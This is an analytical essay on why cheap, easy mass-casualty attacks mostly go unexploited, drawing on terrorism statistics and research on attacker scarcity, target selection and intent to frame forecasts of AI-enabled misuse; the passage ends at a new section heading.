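# Why easy catastrophic attacks mostly go unexploited, and what that means for forecasting AI misuse

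## The puzzle: many possible attacks, few actual ones

Mass-casualty attacks are meant to kill or injure many people at once. The best-known kinds, such as shootings and vehicle attacks in crowded places, require little training and no rare materials, and ordinary people in many countries have had the means for decades. Yet in countries at peace, these attacks are rare, and far less common than ordinary murder. Criminologists, terrorism researchers and security writers have proposed several explanations, and forecasts of AI misuse depend on which is correct. An AI system that supplies technical help could greatly increase the number of attacks if a lack of means has kept that number low, but it may change little if the limit has been a lack of willing people.

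In May 2010, days after a car bomb failed in New York's Times Square, the security writer Bruce Schneier asked in *Why Aren't There More Terrorist Attacks?* why the United States had been so safe since the attacks of 11 September 2001. He wrote that weapons and crowds are easy to find there, and that someone willing to die needs little planning.

He gave three answers. First, the attack itself is the easiest part. It is harder to assemble people, a plan and materials beforehand without making a mistake or getting arrested. Second, terrorists are far scarcer than political rhetoric suggested, and amateurs with no link to al-Qaeda's leadership were behind most of the foiled American plots. Third, small attacks did little for a group like al-Qaeda, because terrorism is aimed at an audience, including the group's own potential supporters, and after 2001 only something spectacular would impress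 them.

Schneier then qualified his argument. He wrote that terrorism is hard for an organisation trying to make a statement inside the United States, but easy for a loner who just wants to "go out with a bang". His points about conspiracies and about impressing supporters therefore explain only why organisations seldom attack. Of the reasons he gave, only the shortage of willing people can explain why lone actors (people who plan and carry out an attack without an organisation's direction) also seldom do.

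### The count of attacks

The longest-running public record is the Global Terrorism Database, which begins in 1970. The National Consortium for the Study of Terrorism and Responses to Terrorism (START) at the University of Maryland compiles it. The database covers politically or ideologically motivated attacks by non-state actors. According to Our World in Data's *Number of terrorist attacks* (2023), it excludes state terrorism, lawful warfare, crime for profit, personal disputes and most US school shootings.

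Gary LaFree, then START's director, noted in *Six reasons why stopping terrorism is so challenging* (2017) that in many recent years the United States had fewer than 25 terrorist attacks, compared with about 13,000 homicides and 360,000 robberies a year. However, Security Magazine reported that START's US total for 2018 was the highest since 1982.

Most of these attacks did little harm, and more than half of those in the database killed nobody. Only 17 of more than 156,000 attacks worldwide, about one in 9,000, killed more than 300 people. Al-Qaeda, which American policy of the period treated as the main threat, carried out 59 attacks up to 2017, only five of them after 2008. LaFree warned that such rare events provide little data for statistical analysis.

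Counts of attacks in the United States in 2025 vary considerably depending on what they include. The lowest, in the Institute for Economics & Peace's *Global Terrorism Index 2026* (2026), is 13 attacks and 28 deaths. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, recorded 40 attacks and 31 deaths, according to WaterISAC's *(TLP:CLEAR) Center for Strategic and International Studies* (2026), a security bulletin for water utilities. ISD's *The 2025 Annual Review of Plots and Attacks Across the US* (2026) lists 74 attacks and plots tied to extremist movements or online radicalisation, involving 92 people.

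The highest count comes from a newer START database, Terrorism and Targeted Violence (T2V), which includes failed and foiled plots. START's *August News* (2026) reports 332 terrorism events for 2025, up from 235 in 2024, and 42 deaths, up from 10. Some of the variation between counts is unavoidable because classifying an incident as terrorism takes judgment, as CSIS's *U.S. Terrorism Incidents Dataset* (2026) acknowledges. The death counts differ much less than the attack counts, probably because researchers disagree less about a killing than about an arson or an abandoned plan.

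Murder still kills far more people than terrorism. The FBI's *UCR Summary of Reported Crimes in the Nation, 2025* (2026) estimates 4.1 murders per 100,000 people, equal to the lowest rate since the series began in 1936. That is about 14,000 murders, or roughly 330 for every death in START's terrorism count.

Murders fell by 18 per cent in 2025 while terrorism deaths rose. Murders fell a further 23 per cent in the first half of 2026, according to preliminary FBI figures, while WaterISAC counted at least four extremist attacks in the United States between 28 February, when American military action in Iran began, and early June. Terrorism totals are so small that one attack can create an apparent trend. The vehicle attack in New Orleans on New Year's Day 2025 killed 14 people, a third of the year's terrorism deaths on START's count and half on the lowest count.

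Worldwide, the Institute for Economics & Peace counted 2,944 attacks and 5,582 deaths in 2025, fewer than two deaths per attack. Only one attack killed more than 100 people, down from five in 2024. Only about one per cent of the deaths occurred outside countries affected by conflict. Organisations fighting a war can recruit, train and hold territory, so it isn't puzzling that they carry out mass killings. Schneier made the same exception for groups who believe they are driving out an occupier.

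The puzzle concerns countries like those in the West, where the same index recorded 53 attacks and 57 deaths in 2025. Lone actors carried out 93 per cent of the fatal attacks there over the past five years. *Global Terrorism Threat Assessment 2026* (Byman, Margolis and colleagues, 2026) likewise attributes the threat inside the United States mainly to lone actors and loose networks. Schneier thought an attack was easy for such people.

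His view that small attacks no longer served a large organisation has held up less well, because Islamic State claimed the New Orleans attack, which one man carried out with a vehicle.

### Cheap, easy and catastrophic

Arguments about this record often conflate three properties. An attack is cheap if it requires little money and few materials. It is easy if a person without special skill can complete every step, including the preparation, when someone might notice. It is catastrophic if it would kill thousands of people or more, which is more than nearly any attack in the record.

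An attack that costs little can still be hard to carry out. Schneier pointed to the men who tried to bring down airliners with bombs hidden in a shoe and in underwear. Both had some organised help from abroad, and both failed. An easy attack can also fall well short of catastrophe. In December 2025, two gunmen killed 15 people at Bondi Beach in the worst terrorist attack in Australia's history. The death toll was about one two-hundredth of that of 11 September 2001.

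The attacks of 2001 cost little for the damage they did, but they took an organisation and a long conspiracy, and in Schneier's judgment they "just barely succeeded". So in practice, attacks have seldom, if ever, been both easy and catastrophic, though counting past attacks cannot settle whether one could be.

The evidence is also lopsided, with plenty of it on cheap, deadly attacks. *Terrorism and Targeted Violence (T2V) in the United States* (Kane, 2026) covers 2,976 successful, failed and foiled attacks over three years. These include terrorism, hate crimes, school and workplace violence, and public attacks over personal grievances. Researchers can use such a collection to study who the attackers were, what they wanted and how often they achieved it.

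There is almost no data on catastrophic attacks. LaFree lists 17 attacks with more than 300 deaths worldwide over nearly half a century, and only the attacks of 2001 killed close to 3,000 people. The Hamas attack on Israel in October 2023 is a later case, with 1,150 deaths in the Institute for Economics & Peace's data, and Hamas had as many fighters as an army. The distribution of deaths is heavy-tailed, meaning that most attacks are small while a few very large ones account for much of the harm, so a long run of small attacks is weak evidence of how large the next big one will be. Even a confident explanation of why people rarely drive into crowds may not apply well to attacks that nobody has yet managed to carry out.

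### Attempts and successes

Forecasting from a count of attacks requires splitting the count into parts. Two of these parts, intent and capability, describe people. Intent means wanting to carry out a given kind of attack enough to act on it. Capability means having the skill, money, materials and organisation to complete it. Many people are capable of some kinds of mass-casualty attack but have no intent, while a few have the intent but lack the capability.

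Two more terms describe rates. The attempt rate is the number of people per million per year who start working on a given kind of attack. The success rate is the share of attempts that achieve what the attacker set out to do. They combine in a simple identity:

*expected successful attacks per year = people able to try (in millions) × attempt rate × success rate*

"Expected" here means the average over many years, so an expected value of 0.1 stands for one successful attack a decade.

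The identity holds by definition, but it shows how little a low count of successful attacks reveals on its own. Suppose two countries each have ten million people able to try some kind of attack, and one successful attack a year. A newspaper reader would see no difference between them, even if two people a year tried in one country and a hundred tried in the other.

Now suppose that a new tool rescues one in ten of the attempts that would otherwise have failed.

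| | Few attempts | Many failures |
|---|---|---|
| People able to try | 10 million | 10 million |
| Attempt rate (per million per year) | 0.2 | 10 |
| Attempts per year | 2 | 100 |
| Success rate | 50% | 1% |
| Successful attacks per year | 1 | 1 |
| The same, once the tool rescues one failure in ten | 1.1 | 10.9 |
| The same, if twice as many people are able to try | 2 | 2 |

The tool adds one attack a decade in the first country, where few people try, but multiplies attacks almost elevenfold in the second, where many people try and fail. Even a perfect tool could only double the number of attacks in the first country, because people there make just two attempts a year. In the second, it could increase the number a hundredfold.

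The last row covers a different effect, in which a tool may also allow attacks by people who could not have tried before. Harm in both countries then rises in proportion to the number of people able to try, under the large assumption that the newcomers are as willing and as competent as the rest.

Uplift is how much more a person can do with an AI system than with the tools they would otherwise use. It can raise the success rate and increase the number of people able to try. Whether it also changes the attempt rate is harder to say, because these factors depend on one another. Someone who expects to fail may never start, so a low attempt rate can reflect difficulty as much as goodwill. A tool that makes success look more likely could therefore lead to attempts that would not otherwise have happened.

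Real figures give a rough idea of which imaginary country the United States resembles, at least for familiar kinds of attack. START counted 332 terrorism events in 2025, or about one per million residents in a population of about 342 million. Across all T2V events from January 2023 to October 2024, it reported that attackers used their weapon in 52.8 per cent of cases, police foiled 42.9 per cent beforehand, and 4.3 per cent failed in the attempt. START counts the first group as successful even when nobody was hurt, so success doesn't necessarily mean that attackers achieved what they wanted. Terrorist and school attacks were more likely to fail or be foiled than to succeed.

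The rate is lower under a stricter standard that counts only events with casualties. HSToday's *Report Tracks Nearly 3,000 Terrorism and Targeted Violence Incidents Across U.S* found that 26.2 per cent of events from 2023 to 2025, or 781 attacks, caused casualties, and that 491 victims died in them. Nearly half of the perpetrators had meant to strike four or more people, so many fell well short of their aim.

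Still, if every event in the database had caused casualties, there would have been about four times as many attacks with casualties, and the total would still have been a tiny fraction of the number of murders. For familiar kinds of attack, the United States looks more like the country where few people try.

That reading is tentative for two reasons. The first is that success varies sharply with who is trying. The Institute for Economics & Peace reports that authorities foiled 97 per cent of terrorist plots involving a minor between 2022 and 2025, against 68 per cent of plots by adults alone. In principle, then, the success rate of plots involving minors could rise a great deal. But most of these plots ended because somebody found out about them, and a tool that helps with technical problems does not necessarily help a teenager avoid detection.

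The other reason is that no database includes people who worked on an attack for a week, got stuck and gave up. Counting them would raise the number of attempts and lower the success rate. Nobody knows how many there are, and they may be more common for technically demanding attacks, where there is more to get stuck on.

### Five explanations

Five explanations for the low count compete, though several could hold at once.

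- Few people want to kill strangers at random, and fewer still act on the wish, so that attacks are limited by a shortage of attackers more than of means (attacker scarcity).
- People who do attack usually want something other than the most deaths, and they choose their victims and weapons accordingly (target selection).
- The attacks are harder than they look, partly because they call on tacit knowledge, the kind of skill that people learn by practice and cannot easily pass on in writing.
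- The idea has not spread, since attackers tend to imitate attacks they have seen or heard about (the copycat effect) and many possible attacks offer no example to imitate.
- Attackers settle for what already works, and have little reason to experiment while a familiar method serves them.

If attacks are rare mainly because they are difficult, then many people try and fail, and better tools alone would increase the danger. The other four explanations attribute the rarity mostly to how few people try, so the danger from AI depends much more on whether it changes what people want, what occurs to them, or what they think they could get away with.

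## Few people want to kill at random, and fewer act

The claim that few people attempt attacks is easiest to defend for attacks that need almost no skill, because difficulty cannot explain why those are rare. Days after the London Bridge attack in June 2017, the terrorism researcher Brian Michael Jenkins asked in RAND's *Why Aren't There More Terrorist Attacks Like the One in London?* why such attacks were not happening almost daily.

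Jenkins used Pew Research Center surveys in which 5 per cent of American Muslims had a favourable view of violent jihadists. He estimated that this meant roughly 60,000 adult men in a population of 3.3 million. The 20 jihadist attacks in the United States since September 2001 had killed an average of about five people each. If 60,000 attackers each killed that many, 300,000 people would die, and even 1 per cent of them would kill about as many people as the September 2001 attacks did. Yet in nearly 16 years only 25 homegrown jihadists (people who had radicalised inside the country) had carried out attacks, and they had killed fewer than 100 people.

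The 60,000 is an estimate of how many men would express sympathy to a pollster, not how many had ever thought of killing anyone. Twenty-five attackers are about 0.04 per cent of it, or one in 2,400. (Jenkins wrote "a few ten-thousandths of 1%", which is about a hundred times too low.) The set of sympathisers also changed over the 16 years, as boys grew up and men changed their minds, so the attackers' share of everyone who ever belonged to it is lower still. The comparison is good evidence that sympathy poorly predicts who will attack, but it cannot show that the other 59,975 men wanted to attack and held back.

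The sociologist Charles Kurzman had asked much the same question six years earlier in *The Missing Martyrs* (2011). The book begins with an attack on his own campus, the University of North Carolina, where a recent graduate drove a rented car at students in 2006. The driver meant to kill as many people as possible, but he injured nine and killed nobody. Kurzman wanted to know why so few people did the same, given how easy violence is and how common anti-Western feeling was in parts of the Muslim world. According to Publishers Weekly's review, his answers include a long tradition of liberal Islamic thought, a backlash among Muslims against the militants, and "radical sheik", his pun on "radical chic", the fashion for admiring revolutionaries from a safe distance.

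In 2006, John Mueller, a political scientist at Ohio State University, had gone further, proposing in *Is There Still a Terrorist Threat?* that "almost no terrorists exist in the United States" and that few people abroad had the means or the inclination to strike it. Intelligence estimates in 2002 had put the number of al-Qaeda terrorists and supporters in the country as high as 5,000, but the FBI admitted in a secret 2005 report that it had not identified a single true sleeper cell after more than three years of searching.

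Mueller then considered rival explanations for the lack of attacks. He argued that better security could not be the whole explanation, because the country had also gone without an attack in the five years before September 2001, when it did much less to protect itself. The invasion of Afghanistan could not fully explain it either, because the men who killed 191 people in Madrid in 2004 had never been there. He also doubted that al-Qaeda was biding its time, since the Madrid group had conceived and carried out its attack within six months.

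This is an argument by elimination, so its strength depends on its list of alternatives. Mueller also overstated the record when he wrote that there had been no terrorist incidents in the United States for five years. A table he later published with the engineer Mark Stewart in *The Terrorism Delusion* (2012) includes two in that period: a 2002 shooting at Los Angeles airport that killed two people, and the campus attack in North Carolina. His phrase "almost no terrorists" fits the record better.

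### From belief to action

Before someone with an extreme belief kills for it, they have to approve of violence, be willing to commit it themselves, accept that they will probably die or go to prison, and persist until the day of the attack. Nobody seems to have followed one group of people through all four steps, so the evidence comes from separate studies of different steps. Much of the survey evidence concerns Muslims because researchers and governments focused on them after 2001.

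Only a minority of people approve of terrorist attacks, and fewer approve strongly. In the surveys that Jenkins used, 7 per cent of American Muslims thought suicide bombing and similar tactics were "sometimes justified", and 1 per cent thought they were often justified. Support can also fall sharply when the victims are from people's own community. Mueller cites a Pew poll in Jordan, where the share of people with a lot of confidence in Osama bin Laden fell from 25 per cent to less than 1 per cent after bombers attacked a wedding at a hotel there in 2005.

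Most people who come to approve of terrorist violence never take part in it. In *Non-Involvement in Terrorist Violence* (2020), Bart Schuurman, a terrorism researcher at Leiden University, describes this as the most common outcome of radicalisation. Most extremists either do nothing about their beliefs or do something short of an attack, such as raising money or spreading propaganda.

*Understanding (non)involvement in terrorist violence* (Schuurman and Carthy, 2023) compared 103 extremists who had helped plan, prepare or carry out a terrorist attack with 103 who had not. All 206 were from Europe and North America and supported such violence in principle. Half were jihadists and half were right-wing extremists. Schuurman and Carthy chose non-attackers who had since left extremism, which makes it less likely that an arrest was all that had stopped them. Many of these non-attackers had committed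 hate crimes.

| During radicalisation | Attackers | Non-attackers |
|---|---|---|
| Had access to firearms or explosives | 83 of 103 | 38 of 99 |
| Had stated an intent to do deadly or terrorist violence | 67 of 98 | 28 of 98 |
| Had joined an extremist group | 58 of 103 | 86 of 103 |
| Took part in non-violent activism | 26 of 103 | 67 of 103 |
| Were raising children | 15 of 103 | 35 of 102 |

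The totals differ because some information was missing. More than a quarter of the non-attackers had talked of violence but never tried it, so a threat is not proof of intent.

Schuurman and Carthy also tested ten factors together in a statistical model. The strongest was alignment with a group or movement that regards violence as the only effective strategy, which multiplied the odds of involvement by about 14, although the sample was small and the plausible range is 5 to 42. The researchers chose equal numbers of attackers and non-attackers, so their study cannot be used to estimate the share of extremists who attack. If that share were one in 1,000, multiplying the odds by 14 would raise it to about 14 in 1,000, and more than 98 per cent of people with this risk factor would still never attack anyone.

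Some findings in this field differ between samples. In Schuurman and Carthy's data, the attackers had longer criminal records, but a Dutch dissertation summarised by the crime research institute NSCR found no striking difference in criminal past between violent and non-violent terrorist suspects.

The prospect of death or prison further reduces the number of people who would carry out an attack. Kevin Drum argued in Mother Jones' *Suicide Is the Gating Item That Prevents Most Cases of Small-Scale Terror* (2016) that the main shortage is of people willing to die for a cause or spend their lives in prison for it. Drum offered no data, but the figures on parents are consistent with his argument. With the other factors held constant, people raising children had about four-fifths lower odds of involvement. Parents have more to lose, but they may also be busier, or have been calmer to begin with.

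Carrying out an attack also takes persistence, and some recruits give up. In 2001 an al-Qaeda recruiter persuaded seven young men from Lackawanna, New York, to attend a training camp in Afghanistan. According to Mueller and Stewart, six came home appalled by what they had seen and helped to dissuade others who had planned to follow. Jenkins saw the same weakness in online recruitment, where sympathisers can make their threats, "then turn off the computer and get a beer". Relatives and friends talk some of those who remain committed out of it, and undercover police catch others.

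### The brakes inside violent groups

Organisations also hold back. Busher, Holbrook and Macklin (2018) wrote in *The internal brakes on violent escalation* that "most groups do less violence than they are capable of." They studied British and international jihadists, the British extreme right of the 1990s, and the British animal liberation movement from the mid-1970s to the early 2000s. In each movement, they looked for members' own attempts to limit the violence and sorted these into five kinds of brake.

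Some brakes were strategic. Members argued that more violence would bring repression, lose public support or fail, and doubts about winning a violent struggle were among the most common brakes in all three movements. The British National Party, a far-right party, moved away from street violence in the 1990s partly because its members concluded they could not out-fight their anti-fascist opponents. Other brakes were moral, such as the rules al-Qaeda's leaders issued on whom their followers could attack. A third kind depended on self-image. Some American white nationalists rejected mass-casualty attacks because they saw themselves as normal people and such attacks as "sociopathic". The remaining two kinds came from softer boundaries between the group and its supposed enemies, and from how the group organised itself.

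Some of these brakes involved penalties. After an arson attack on a pub put bystanders at risk, an animal liberation support group withheld the money it usually gave to activists facing trial, and no similar attack followed. Other brakes failed, as when al-Qaeda's leaders tried to restrain Abu Musab al-Zarqawi, their commander in Iraq. Busher and colleagues described the brakes but did not measure how much violence each one prevents, so their work is better evidence that restraint exists than of how strong it is.

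Surprisingly, the table above shows that attackers were less likely than non-attackers to have joined an extremist group. Schuurman and Carthy suggest that most such groups in Western countries know how powerful the state is and teach their members to stop just short of terrorism. Groups also turn away people who seem erratic, some of whom may go on to act alone. Earlier studies found that membership made violence more likely. Schuurman and Carthy think the results differ partly because those studies included violence other than terrorism, such as hate crime, and did not separate groups that rely wholly on violence from the rest.

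A group gives its members money, skills and help, but it also surrounds them with people who may object. Someone acting alone has neither the support nor the objections. An AI system, or anything else that supplied the missing support, would therefore remove a reason to join a group and, with it, some of the restraint. This is an untested inference from these findings.

### Do skill and intent meet in one person?

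Attackers are even scarcer when an attack demands expertise, because the people able to carry it out seldom want to. David Manheim, who founded the Association for Long Term Existence and Resilience, said in Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* (2026) that "most people don't want to do terrorism", because "they're busy". The article added that people with the motive rarely also have the deep biological expertise and the resources. The United States produces nearly 10,000 PhDs in the biological and biomedical sciences every year, yet its deadliest biological attack of modern times is still the anthrax letters of 2001, which killed five people.

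The near-absence of attacks by biologists is weaker evidence than it looks, because such attacks would be rare even if expertise had no effect on intent. Twenty-five years at that pace would yield at most 250,000 biologists. START counted about one terrorism event per million US residents in 2025. If biologists were as prone to terrorism as everyone else, they would produce about one event of any kind every four years, and most of those would involve ordinary weapons.

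There are better reasons to think that people who intend to carry out attacks tend to lack the skill. Mueller and Stewart quote the journalist Shikha Dalmia's list of what a capable terrorist must be, including radical enough to die, meticulous about logistics, able to work without outside help, disciplined enough to keep the secret and tough enough not to crack. They found few such people among the 50 cases of Islamist terrorism against the United States that they reviewed. The case studies mostly used words like "incompetent" and "amateurish". In Schuurman and Carthy's data, attackers averaged 2.7 on a six-point scale of self-control, against 3.9 for non-attackers, and tended to have poorer social skills. Low self-control may make someone more likely to turn violent, but it is a handicap in any long technical project.

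The best-known evidence on the other side comes from a 2009 paper by Gambetta and Hertog. *Why are there so many Engineers among Islamic Radicals?* lists 404 members of violent Islamist groups in the Muslim world. Of the 196 with some higher education, Gambetta and Hertog could identify the subject for 178, and 78 of those (44 per cent) had studied engineering. Engineers made up only about 18 per cent of male students in the same countries, so the odds of having studied engineering were about three and a half times as high in the militant group.

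The pattern recurred among 265 Islamist extremists who had lived in Western countries. Of the 22 whose university subject was known, 13 were engineers. That is a small sample, and missing information could have distorted the figure. Still, engineers appeared across many groups and countries, with Saudi Arabia as the one clear exception, so technical education evidently does not keep people out of violent movements.

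However, Gambetta and Hertog found no evidence that groups generally selected engineers for their technical skill, although three of the four pilots in the September 2001 attacks were engineers. Many engineers in Hamas held management posts with no technical function. Gambetta and Hertog prefer an explanation that combines the frustrated ambitions of graduates in stagnant economies with a liking for order and clear answers, which may draw some people to both engineering and radical Islamism. Their main sample included 78 engineers but only 23 members who had studied medicine, pharmacology or the basic sciences, so the finding does not easily extend to biologists.

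Gambetta and Hertog stress that militant engineers are a minuscule share of all engineers, and a tiny probability multiplied by three or four is still tiny. Their work rules out the comforting idea that education and murderous intent exclude each other, but not the weaker claim that the two rarely occur together.

### Would-be attackers whom the record misses

It would be wrong to call attackers scarce if the record left out many people who tried. Counting only completed attacks does understate how many people intended to attack. According to Jenkins, by 2017 American authorities had uncovered and thwarted more than three-quarters of the terrorist plots since September 2001, and most of these plots involved one person. On that basis, his 25 attackers represent at least 100 people who meant to attack, or about one in 600 of the sympathisers.

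Foiled plots can also overstate how many people would act. Somebody committed or attempted violence in only seven of Mueller and Stewart's 50 cases. They classify another 24 as plots that the authorities essentially created or did much to advance, usually through an informant. Some of those suspects might never have done anything alone, though Mueller and Stewart accept that a few could have caused serious, small-scale harm. The public cases are also incomplete, since the FBI has estimated that only one terrorism case in four leads to terrorism charges. But multiplying all 50 cases by four still gives only 200 in about a decade, in a country of more than 300 million people.

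Deterrence is harder to measure. Jenkins notes that would-be jihadists keep their conspiracies tiny because any recruit might be an informant. Others may never start because they expect to be caught. They look like part of the peaceful majority, but a tool that made detection seem less likely could change their minds.

The pool of willing people also grows and shrinks. In the 1970s the United States had 60 to 70 terrorist incidents a year, mostly bombings, according to figures from Jenkins that Mueller and Stewart cite. Tens of thousands of foreign volunteers went to fight the Soviet troops who invaded Afghanistan in 1979, but very few went to fight the American troops who invaded in 2001. The politics had changed a great deal by then, though joining a war in Afghanistan was hardly any easier or harder technically.

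Islamic State's rise and decline had a similar effect inside the United States. Mueller (2016) counted 14 plots inspired by the group in 2015 and only two in the first part of 2016, and expected the decline to continue as the group lost ground in the Middle East. He had been dismissive of the domestic danger for years. The Orlando nightclub shooting, in which one gunman killed 49 people, came seven months after he compared many American terrorists to the Three Stooges and predicted that any damage they did would be "on an extremely small scale". *Awkward timing* (Lott, 2015) reports that he made these remarks in November 2015, days after the Paris attacks.

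*The Missing Martyrs*, a United Nations Alliance of Civilizations notice of Kurzman's book, says Islamist terrorists killed at most three dozen people in the United States, out of 140,000 murders since September 2001. A later Deseret News article, *Why are there so few Muslim terrorists?*, gives 123 out of more than 240,000. If the two sources counted in the same way, Islamist terrorists committed about 87 of the 100,000 or so murders in between, more than three times their earlier share. More than half of the 87 died in Orlando. The share was still below one in 1,000, so Mueller was right about the number of attackers but too confident about how much harm one of them could do.

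Even a very low rate of willingness to commit mass murder can leave thousands of potential attackers. If one person in a million worldwide were willing, there would be about 8,000 of them. The scarcity of attackers also doesn't answer the warning from Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, because a single attacker would be enough. In a 2026 essay that Transformer quotes, he worries that if many malicious people gain an easy way to kill millions, "sooner or later one of them will do it".

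### What scarcity predicts if tools improve

To illustrate the prediction with invented numbers, suppose that a country of 300 million people has 3,000 who are willing to commit mass murder, or one in 100,000, and that one person in 1,000 has the skill for some technically demanding attack. If skill and willingness are unrelated, three people have both. If skilled people are three and a half times as likely to be willing, as the odds for engineers might suggest, about ten do.

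If an AI system gives the same skill to one person in ten, the overlap rises from three people to 300. If it gives the skill to everybody, the overlap reaches its maximum of 3,000. For an attack that anyone could already carry out, the overlap was already 3,000, and better tools do not change it.

The scarcity of willing people limits the number of attackers, so how much a tool matters depends on how many of those people a lack of skill was holding back. This view predicts little change for familiar attacks, but for demanding ones it allows for a very large proportional increase from a number close to zero. That is why one forecaster can find the same premise reassuring and another find it alarming. The 3,000 is also an upper limit because someone willing to kill many people may have no interest in this particular method.

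The ceiling limits the number of attackers but not how many people each one kills. Jenkins's 20 attacks killed about five people each, or 100 in all. With tools that made each attack ten times as deadly, the same few people would have killed 1,000.

The ceiling itself may also move. Access to weapons was the second-strongest predictor in Schuurman and Carthy's model, multiplying the odds of involvement by about ten. This may be because people who have decided to attack then get weapons. Schuurman and Carthy also point to research suggesting that having a weapon strengthens self-efficacy, a person's belief that they can carry something through. If that is right, better tools could raise the ceiling.

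If people's willingness to attack doesn't depend on the means available, attempts should continue to rise and fall with wars and political movements, as they did after 1979 and again with Islamic State, and the release of more capable tools should not affect how many there are. A lasting rise in attempts that tracked the release of such tools rather than political events would count against the simple form of the scarcity view.

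## Attackers usually want something other than the most deaths

Terrorists generally want to hurt a particular enemy, impress an audience or win a concession, and they choose victims and weapons that serve those goals. If so, they will pass over many deadly options for reasons unrelated to difficulty.

### Whom attackers choose

C. J. M. Drake argued in a 1998 article on ideology and target selection that terrorists' beliefs give them a motive for violence and a moral framework for judging other people. They feel justified in attacking anyone they think has broken its rules, and they blame the victims or somebody else for the violence. Drake's examples include the Provisional IRA's killing of Ian Gow, a friend of the British prime minister Margaret Thatcher. A group that only wanted a high death toll would have had no reason to single him out.

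In *Explaining Lone Wolf Target Selection in the United States*, Becker (2014) checked whether the same is true of people who act alone. He collected 84 attacks and attempts between 1940 and 2012, in which 134 people died, or 1.6 per case. In 80 of them, the target belonged to a group that the attacker had identified as an enemy in political statements. In the other four, the attacker either died before anyone could establish a motive or was mentally disabled. Becker concluded that many lone actors may have psychological disorders, but that these have little influence on whom they attack.

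The 80 out of 84 figure is less impressive than it sounds. Becker included only violence driven by ideology, which already excluded most attackers who chose their victims at random. Many targets also fit an enemy as broad as "the government." The finding still shows that these attackers could pick victims who fit their beliefs.

Most attackers chose a convenient target from those their beliefs allowed, and nearly 60 per cent struck on their daily routes or in places they often visited. The man who shot people outside the CIA's headquarters in 1993 had passed the exit almost every day as a courier. Those who went further often had to, because their enemy was somewhere else. A North Carolina farmer angry about tobacco policy drove his tractor to Washington and threatened to set off a bomb, and an anti-abortion extremist travelled from Jersey City to Buffalo to kill a doctor.

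Convenience seems to matter for weapons too. Guns were the main weapon in 55 per cent of Becker's cases, but in only about 13 per cent of all terrorist attacks on the United States between 1970 and 2011. He attributed the difference to lone actors' limited resources, since guns are easy to get in the United States and take less expertise than the alternatives. Imitation could produce the same pattern. *Extreme Ideologies, Situational Factors, and Terrorists’ Target Selection* (2020) also reports that ideology and type of weapon were among the factors most closely associated with the choice of target. That association could run in either direction, because some people choose a weapon to suit their target and others choose a target to suit the weapon they own.

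A target's fame matters less consistently than one might expect. *Empirical Evidence for Terrorist Targeting Frameworks*, from the British security research centre CREST, compares 184 terrorism cases in the United Kingdom from 2015 to 2021 with the checklists that planners use to judge which places are at risk. Most of the cases came from Northern Ireland and fitted the checklists badly. In the 22 from Great Britain, attackers tended to avoid places that were far away, well guarded or irrelevant to their cause, but whether a place was iconic made no clear difference. Some attackers changed their plans at the last minute, and the researchers doubt that anyone can predict targets well.

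Still, a famous setting attracts some attackers. Jenkins told Maclean's, in *Why do terrorists target airports so frequently?*, that an attack at an airport gets more attention than one with the same number of casualties elsewhere. He compared this to people traveling to the Golden Gate Bridge to kill themselves, although San Francisco has plenty of other bridges and tall buildings.

Even an attacker set on mass murder can be selective. Anders Behring Breivik, the far-right terrorist who killed 77 people in Norway in July 2011, wanted many deaths, but he also wanted them to fit his cause and his picture of himself. He regarded Muslims as an enemy, but he attacked the government and the Labour Party's youth camp instead, because he held the party responsible for immigration and because an earlier racist killing had caused public outrage. His craving for attention influenced the scale of the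 attack.

### People watching and people dead

In 1975 Jenkins told a meeting at Los Alamos that "terrorists want a lot of people watching, not a lot of people dead", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Calmly taking terror's measure* (2008). He came up with the line while thinking about nuclear terrorism. He thought anything "nuclear" would attract terrorists because the word alone would frighten people, so he considered an alarming hoax the most likely threat.

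Jenkins later told PBS that terrorism is theatre and that the victims' identities make no difference to the terrorists. This seems to contradict Drake, who treats the victims' supposed guilt as central. The two views are compatible if terrorists care what kind of person they kill but not which individual. A group may need its victims to be soldiers or officials for the audience to understand the message, without caring which soldiers or officials they are.

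For many groups, part of that audience is a community they depend on for shelter, money and recruits. Killings that this community finds unacceptable put that support at risk. This helps to explain why organisations such as the IRA and the Basque group ETA often gave warnings before their bombs exploded, even though the warnings made the attacks less deadly. Lone actors don't depend on a community in this way. Becker found that about 60 per cent of them chose civilian targets, and that those who attacked officials or soldiers mostly did so for ideological reasons. He saw little sign that they were trying to win public support, though he could not rule it out.

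Jenkins revised his view as attacks became deadlier. In RAND's *This Time It Is Different*, published five days after the September 2001 attacks, he wrote that religious fanaticism had eroded the limits terrorists used to set themselves. He said people who believed they were killing for God did not worry about alienating supporters, and he now saw "no constraints" on what they would use.

By 2008 he attributed the change almost entirely to motive. He told the Los Angeles Times that terrorists could have done the same things 30 years earlier, and that the big difference was the shift from political to religious zeal. If he was right, a change in what attackers wanted made terrorism much deadlier without any new technology.

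Other research supports part of this. Asal's *The Softest of Targets* identified religious ideology as the decisive factor in whether an organisation starts attacking undefended civilians. The economist Todd Sandler told the NSF, the American science funding agency, that his analysis of trends linked the growing deadliness of terrorism to religious groups and amateurs. Neither finding shows that motive was the only thing that changed. Al-Qaeda also had training camps and a government willing to host it, advantages that few groups of the 1970s had.

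Al-Qaeda's leaders had political reasons for killing on that scale. Libicki, Chalk and Sisson (2007), in *Exploring Terrorist Targeting Preferences*, a study for RAND, tested four accounts of how its attacks were supposed to serve its goal, a restored caliphate free of Western influence:

- Coercion: casualties would frighten the United States into leaving the Islamic world.
- Damage: economic losses would make it less able to intervene there.
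- Rally: attacks would attract recruits and supporters.
- Franchise: local jihadists were pursuing their own agendas with little more than al-Qaeda's encouragement.

They compared these with 14 major attacks, a survey of terrorism experts and al-Qaeda's own statements. Coercion and damage fitted best. The franchise account matched most of the attacks after September 2001, but was little help in predicting what might happen next in the United States unless such groups were active there. The rally account fitted less well, which casts some doubt on Schneier's suggestion that al-Qaeda held back from small attacks because they would not impress its supporters.

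On the coercion account, al-Qaeda wanted many deaths as a means to something else. Such a group has reason to kill more people if it expects that to produce concessions, and to hold back if it expects the opposite. Jenkins's dictum is therefore a poor guide to what al-Qaeda would do, though it still describes many attackers. Most terrorist attacks kill nobody, but some of those are failed attempts to kill, and nearly half of the perpetrators in START's recent American data meant to strike several people. This evidence supports little more than the claim that attackers usually want something other than the most deaths.

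### Is terrorism a strategy?

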